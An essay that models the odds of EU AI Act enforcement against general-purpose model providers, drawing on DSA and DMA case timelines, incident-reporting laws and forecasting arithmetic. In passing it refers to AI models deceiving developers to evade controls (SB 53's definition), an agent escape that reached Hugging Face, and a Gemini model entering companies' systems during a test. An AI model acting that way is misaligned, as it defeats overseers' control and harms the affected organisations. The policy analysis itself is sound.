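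The historical examples are weaker support than they look, because Lupo chose them from industries that ended up with strict rules. Counting only accidents that led to regulation is the same mistake as counting only famous enforcement cases. The review lists several conditions that affect whether an accident changes the law, including loss of life, media coverage and the role of experts, but it does not show how many accidents met those conditions without changing the law.

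The AI Act offers a better test, since its drafters worked mostly from forecasts. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The proposed list of prohibited practices did not include nudification apps, which legislators added only after the Grok incident. The incident revealed a harm that the drafters had missed, and the EU could respond within months because it already had an act to amend.

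Critics worry about harms that never surface as incidents. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built on news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread ones. A hiring program that rejects slightly too many older applicants may never make the news, because each applicant sees only their own rejection. Even severe harm can attract little attention. Among incidents in which a government used a known developer's system on the public, Richards and colleagues found only one response, which was linked to two incidents. The group included wrongful arrests, and in one case a man in Chicago spent almost a year in jail on evidence that prosecutors eventually called insufficient.

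Making policy only after incidents is also poorly suited to harms without a precedent. If a failure could be catastrophic, the first incident may come too late to learn from. Near misses help if somebody records them and regulators take them seriously. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 prompted inquiries although it injured nobody, but it had an identifiable victim and a company that published an account.

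How a regulator sorts reports can make the imbalance worse. Cebrian and colleagues simulated a supervisor that receives 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised testing events and 5 from experts. They assumed that expert reports describe more serious risks and take longer to examine. On those assumptions, I calculate that expert reports make up 12% of the total but about a third of the work. A supervisor that always takes the most serious risks first deals with the gravest dangers but neglects the problems that ordinary users report. Those users may then stop reporting, leaving the supervisor even less aware of their problems. The simulation uses invented numbers, but a small office with a queue of reports could easily fall into the same pattern.

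### Duties to report

Legislators have tried to correct for press coverage by requiring companies to report incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, or two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover the biased hiring program, but it excludes near misses because the harm must have happened. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

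California's law for developers of the most advanced models, SB 53, goes further by requiring them to report some kinds of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Deception counts as a critical safety incident if the model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would probably have to qualify under the deception clause.

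New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That threshold would have produced almost no reports, and those few would have concerned events that everyone already knew about.

These duties are still narrow. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specific to AI as of May 2026. In Europe, the package that brought in the nudification ban in response to one visible incident also postponed the Act's high-risk duties by up to 16 months. Companies will therefore probably have few Article 73 reports to make before December 2027, which delays the main system for finding less visible incidents.

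Incident reports also have to reach people who can act on them. The European rules send some to national authorities and others to the AI Office, but do not require anyone to combine them or publish the results. The American laws do not require public disclosure either. Regulators could use the reports to open cases that the press had not prompted, which would weaken the link between coverage and enforcement, but legislators and researchers would still learn about AI incidents mainly from the news.

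## Forecasting AI governance from a first case

When an authority brings its first case against an AI company, a forecaster has to estimate how much the news changes the odds of a fine, further cases or a new rule. There is little evidence on how accurate such estimates are, so the best guide is usually how similar cases went and how long they took.

### The record on regulation questions

Forecasting sites commonly grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

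In *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025), 85 people on the forecasting site Metaculus estimated a 35% chance that the Commission would classify at least one model as a systemic risk by the end of that year. A 35% forecast has a Brier score of 0.12 if the event does not happen and 0.42 if it does, where lower is better.

A low score can come from easy questions rather than skill. About 3% of the accounting cases in the waves study opened a wave, so someone who answered 3% every time would score about 0.03 without knowing anything about the individual cases. A fair test compares a forecaster with someone who always states the base rate.

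No site appears to publish Brier scores for regulation questions as a group, but the answers to a few individual questions are now known. Three of the forecasts below come from Metaculus's lists of related questions, which appear alongside questions by skmmcj (2025), *Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?*, and by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023). The last comes from Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, a play-money market with little trading.

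| Question | Forecast | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Meta settle the state attorneys general's suit over young users before March 2026? | 33.3% | No | 0.11 |
| Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026? | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Will the US break up Google before 2026? | 0.1% | No | 0.000001 |
| Will the EU's AI Act lead to an enforcement action against a leading lab in 2026? | 63% | Yes | 0.14 |

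The average of 0.06 looks impressive partly because two of the four questions were nearly settled when people answered them. The other two average 0.12. Four forecasts, each taken at one arbitrary moment, are far too few to show whether people are good at predicting regulation.

A forecaster can understand a situation and still score badly. Meta settled with the states, but in August 2026, five months after the deadline. The Manifold market counted a formal request for information as an enforcement action, so the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic met its terms even though the Commission had not opened a case. A trader who took "enforcement action" to mean a fine would have bet the wrong way.

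The question by skmmcj, which drew 85 forecasters, concerned the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Among other things, the DMA bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services. When the question opened on 20 October 2025, the Commission had issued DMA fines on only one day in the 19 months since the duties began. At that rate, the chance of another fine in the remaining ten weeks was about 12%. The Commission fined no one in that time, so a 12% forecast would have scored 0.01.

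### The question and the comparable cases

The same approach can be applied to two questions about the AI Act, as of 5 December 2026. Will the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model under the Act by 31 December 2027? Will it have formal proceedings pending against three or more such providers on that date? A fine counts even if the company appeals, and a request for information does not count as a proceeding.

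The closest comparisons are the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission itself enforces both laws against the largest companies, as it does the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In a case under either law, the Commission usually opens proceedings and investigates, then issues preliminary findings. The company can reply to these before a final decision.

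| Law and company | Proceedings opened | Months to preliminary findings | Further months to fine | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, Apple and Meta | 25 March 2024 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| DMA, Google | 25 March 2024 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| DSA, X | 18 December 2023 | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| DSA, AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| DSA, Temu | 31 October 2024 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The DSA dates come from the European Commission's list of its enforcement steps, updated on 6 November 2026. The fines ranged from €120 million for X to €890 million for Google. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) describes Google as the third company fined under the DMA.

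The table contains only cases that ended in a fine, so a forecast that averages them and ignores unfinished cases would make the Commission look faster than it is. The three DSA fines took about 24 months on average, but the Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and was still issuing preliminary findings 31 months later, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

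The GDPR is a poorer comparison because national authorities enforce it. France fined Google eight months after the complaints of May 2018. Complaints from the same few days led to fines after 38 months in Luxembourg, against Amazon, and after 56 months in Ireland, against Facebook and Instagram. Italy fined OpenAI 19 months after issuing an urgent order against ChatGPT. These four are also cases people remember because they ended in large fines or involved famous companies.

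### Turning the lags into a probability

The Commission's list has 16 cases opened under the DSA, counting Facebook and Instagram as one where the Commission opened their cases together. Twelve of the 16 are at least a year old. None of those twelve led to a fine within 12 months, and neither did any of the first five DMA probes, for a total of 17 cases without a fine in that time.

The true chance is not zero, so a forecaster should correct for the small sample. The rule of succession does this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns 0 in 17 into 1 in 19, or 5%. But the Commission opened all five DMA probes on one day and four DSA cases against pornography sites on another, and cases opened together tend to move at similar speeds. Counting each opening date once leaves ten attempts, and the same rule then gives 1 in 12, or 8%.

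The Commission fined Apple and Meta just under 13 months after opening their cases, so extending the window from 12 to 13 months would make the record one success in ten and double the estimate to 17%. If proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic open in December or January, as expected, between 11 and 12.5 months will remain, so the starting figure is 8%. Adding the four GDPR cases would raise it to 12.5%, but they are the wrong kind of sample for the reasons above.

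If the Commission opened proceedings in mid-December 2026 and matched its fastest time for each stage, three months for the first and ten for the second, it would issue a fine in mid-January 2028. A fine in 2027 would therefore have to come faster than any it has issued under these two laws.

The procedure does not rule this out. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. It also lets the Commission use its investigative powers before opening proceedings, so staff may have done much of the work by then. But the Commission sent X a request for information two months before opening the DSA case, and that case still took two years.

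The starting figure for the other question is much higher. The DMA probes covered three companies on the first day. Under the DSA, the Commission opened a case against a third company less than three months after its case against X, and five companies faced proceedings within a year. Counting both laws as successes gives 3 in 4, or 75%, under the same rule. That is weak evidence, since a third law with a slow start would have lowered the figure to 60%.

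### Adjusting for what is different about the AI Act

The adjustments below are judgements. A multiplier of 0.8 means the condition makes the event 20% less likely than in the comparable cases. Each figure follows from the one above it.

| Step | Fine by the end of 2027 | Three or more providers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 8.3% | 75% |
| Will the expected cases open in time? | × 0.8 = 6.7% | × 0.9 = 68% |
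| Staff | × 0.85 = 5.7% | × 0.75 = 51% |
| Research exemption | × 0.75 = 4.3% | × 0.85 = 43% |
| Politics and rival laws | × 0.9 = 3.8% | × 0.85 = 37% |
| New incidents | × 1.2 = 4.6% | × 1.25 = 46% |
| Information fines and early settlements | + 1 point = 5.6% | × 0.9 = 41% |

An 80% chance that the Commission opens a case by the end of January seems reasonable given the reporting. A later start would leave almost no time for a fine. A spring or summer opening could still lead to three pending cases, so the cut in that column is smaller.

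Staffing is more likely to delay the AI Office's third case than its first fine. The office has only a small team of evaluators, and two difficult investigations could keep enough of them busy to delay a third. Managers would probably protect the first two cases from a shortage. For comparison, Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission hired 51 people for DSA work in 2024, when it sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine formal proceedings. (The Commission's list shows seven openings that year, or nine if Facebook and Instagram are counted separately.)

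The dispute over whether the AI Act covers testing before release lowers the chance of a fine more than the chance that the Commission opens a case. The Commission can open a case while the question is unsettled, but it would want a fine to survive an appeal. Stanciuc reports that it has also asked both companies whether their agents affected organisations based in the EU, and the answers could strengthen or weaken its claim to act. According to PPC Land, the enforcement powers do not apply until August 2027 to models that were on the market before August 2025. The estimated chance of a fine should still be cut only moderately, because companies also contested the DMA and DSA, and the starting figure already reflects that resistance.

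American pressure justifies only a small cut to the forecast, for the same reason. The Commission fined Google in July 2026 despite the threat of new US tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026), and it had fined Apple, Meta and X in the previous year. The companies' position may also make a case easier to defend politically. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for a pause so that safety research could catch up.

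The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a bigger obstacle to reaching three providers, because the Commission could use it instead of the AI Act to pursue harm to chatbot users. The Commission is investigating the chatbot Grok under the DSA, and on 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under it. DSA fines can reach 6% of turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act. A DSA case would show rising attention to AI but would not count towards this forecast.

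New incidents, however, make further enforcement more likely. Soares reports that Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Google is an obvious third target, and OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably object if it were spared. A further incident in 2027 would probably come too late to produce its own fine by December, but it could speed up a case already open. Meta is another candidate because, according to Euronews (2026), it was the only notable Western lab not to sign the Commission's code of practice. Refusing to sign is legal, but Meta must then show its compliance another way.

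A company can also be fined for how it responds to an investigation. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request for information is itself an offence, and a case about a refused request would be much simpler than one about an escaped agent. Sources differ on the maximum fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives 1% of turnover, while the compliance site compliancehub.wiki lists this offence among four that share the 3% limit. The list matches Article 101 of the Act.

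Such fines still look unlikely, and one percentage point is enough to cover them. Companies received roughly 100 DSA requests in 2024, and none was fined within a year of its last request that year. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given little reason so far to expect a refusal. Constantin recounts that both handed over documents voluntarily before the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

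Settlements reduce the number of pending cases. In April 2024 the Commission opened a DSA case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and closed it on 5 August after TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme permanently. This was the first DSA case to end through such commitments, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Regarding the Digital Services Act (April-September 2024)*. The AI Act has a similar procedure, so an AI lab that offered better controls on its test environments might also have its case closed. If OpenAI or Anthropic settled this way, the Commission would need two more targets to reach three.

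The forecast is about 6% for a fine and 41% for three providers. These figures rise to 15% and 63% if every cut in the table is too large by half and the starting figure for a fine is 17%. They fall to 3% and 25% if every cut should be 50% larger and the starting figure for a fine is 5%. The true uncertainty is probably wider for the three-provider question, because its starting figure rests on two laws.

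The estimated chance of a fine is low mostly because of the deadline. Of the eight opening dates at least two years old, three led to a fine within 24 months, and X's fine came less than two weeks before that limit. The rule of succession therefore gives a 40% chance of a fine within 24 months of opening. With the same adjustments, and a 90% chance that a case opens in time, the chance of a fine by the end of 2028 is about a quarter.

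### What the first case itself should change

If the Commission announces in January that it has opened proceedings against both companies, the forecasts should hardly change, although headlines will call it a turning point. The chance of a fine would rise from 6% to 7%, and the chance of three providers from 41% to 46%. The changes are small because the forecasts were already based on the cases being very likely to open.

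Silence from the Commission would be more informative. If it had still opened no case by June, a forecaster should conclude that either the replies had satisfied it or its lawyers were worried about the exemption, and that a fine in 2027 was nearly impossible.

If the true chance of a fine is 7% and a forecaster overreacts to the announcement by predicting 30%, their expected Brier score gets worse by the square of the difference, 0.23², or about 0.05. That is about a fifth of the 0.25 they would score by answering 50% to every question.

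A surprise case should change a forecast much more than one that follows a known incident. If the Commission opened proceedings against a company with no known incident, its staff would have found the problem themselves. That would suggest they were examining the whole industry, which would make several further cases more likely.

### Follow-on cases with low and high triggering

The branching formula, in which each case triggers m others on average, can also address the three-provider question. Two cases opened together would lead to 2m/(1 − m) follow-on cases in the long run, but m is difficult to choose.

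Kentucky's suit against Character.AI gives a high value of m, 0.8. Within a year, American states decided to sue chatbot companies four more times, for a total of five, and 1/(1 − m) equals 5 when m is 0.8. This assumes that Kentucky's suit led to all four later decisions, directly or indirectly, which is very doubtful. The DSA would give an even higher value, 0.94, if the case against X led, directly or indirectly, to all 15 later cases.

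The order of events under the DSA contradicts that reading. The Commission sent requests for information to TikTok and Meta on 19 October 2023 and to AliExpress on 6 November, and opened the case against X on 18 December. So the next three companies to face proceedings were already under examination when the X case opened, and the new law, not that case, had drawn the Commission's attention to them. The same is true of the AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after its powers began. A low value such as 0.2 fits this evidence better.

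Timing also limits how many follow-on cases can open by the end of 2027. The Commission's first case may come five or six months after OpenAI disclosed its incident. If a follow-on case also took six months to prepare, cases opened in January 2027 would lead to others around July, and those would lead to a third round in January 2028, after the deadline. Only the July cases would count, so the expected number of follow-on cases is 2m.

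| | m = 0.2 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected follow-on cases by the end of 2027 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Expected follow-on cases in the long run | 0.5 | 8 |
| Chance of at least one by the end of 2027 | 33% | 80% |
| Chance of at least one against a new company by then | 25% | 69% |

The chances in the table assume that the number of follow-on cases varies at random around its average. The last row allows for repeat cases against the same company, which would not count toward the three providers. Of the 15 DSA cases after the first, 11 were against companies that had not faced one before.

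The earlier estimate of 46%, for a world in which both cases have opened, lies between 25% and 69%. It is well above the figure for m = 0.2 because Google had its own incident, which the Commission could act on even if it had never opened a case against OpenAI.

The forecasts from the two values of m differ far more in the long run than by the end of 2027, so a forecaster who sees one follow-on case next year will still not know whether the total will be one or eight. Eight is also too high for the AI Act, which covers few companies with models this capable, so the Commission would run out of new targets.

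The requests for information offer another check that does not depend on m. Thirteen companies had received a DSA request by the end of January 2024. Four of them faced proceedings by the end of April and six by November 2026. If ten AI providers received requests in August and the same share faced proceedings as in the DSA case by the end of April, about three would, which is the threshold. That supports a forecast around or somewhat below even odds.

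### Signals that should move the forecast

Some observations would justify a large change and others hardly any. The figures below are again judgements, except where the earlier calculations supply them.

| Observation | Fine by the end of 2027 | Three or more providers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on 5 December 2026 | 6% | 41% |
| Both expected cases open by the end of January | 7% | 46% |
| No case open by the end of June 2027 | 1% | 10% |
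| Preliminary findings by the end of February 2027 | 35% | 50% |
| Proceedings open against Google or Meta as well | 7% | 85% |
| A court accepts that the Act does not cover testing | 2% | 20% |
| A new investigation unit with additional staff | 7% | 50% |
| Another American state copies California's deception claim | 6% | 43% |
| New leadership opposed to AI cases | 1% | 15% |

Early preliminary findings would be the strongest sign of a fine. The Commission issued such findings under the two laws on eight dates more than ten months ago, and the findings from three of those dates led to a fine within ten months. Laplace's correction for small samples gives an estimate of 40%, though a slightly lower figure seems right for a disputed law. If the Commission has issued no preliminary findings by mid-March, a fine in 2027 would require it to move from findings to a fine faster than it ever has.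 A forecaster could then lower the estimate to about 2%.

A defeat in court would matter a great deal but is unlikely to come in time. The General Court, the EU's lower court for such disputes, has rejected challenges by Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat to their designation under the DSA (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Zalando's ruling came more than two years after its designation, and Zalando and Amazon have appealed. A provisional order could come much sooner. Amazon won one that let it delay publishing information about advertisers, until the Court of Justice overturned it. A similar order for OpenAI or Anthropic would be an early warning, though a judge can grant one without deciding who is right.

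A new unit is a better sign of future enforcement if the Commission says how many staff it will have and what they will work on. The SEC opened a unit for emerging technologies in the month it started dropping crypto cases, so the name alone is not a good reason to change a forecast. Job advertisements for investigators and lawyers would be stronger evidence, because an office that hires them will need cases for them.

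The effect of a second authority adopting the same legal theory depends on where that authority is. If another state sued OpenAI for breaking its promises about testing, forecasters should expect more such suits in the United States, where nearly every state has a similar consumer law. But they should first check whether the new complaint repeats California's text, since the eight October suits against OpenAI shared lawyers and long passages. In Europe, national authorities cannot enforce these parts of the AI Act, so an American suit would mainly add evidence that the Commission could use.

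A change of leadership would probably have the largest effect on American cases that a single federal agency controls, as it did on crypto enforcement in 2025. The risk is smaller in Brussels before 2028 because the current Commission's term runs until late 2029, but a new commissioner or a new head of the AI Office could still change the office's priorities. The first thing to check would be whether the office keeps sending formal requests for information, since it can stop without announcing it.
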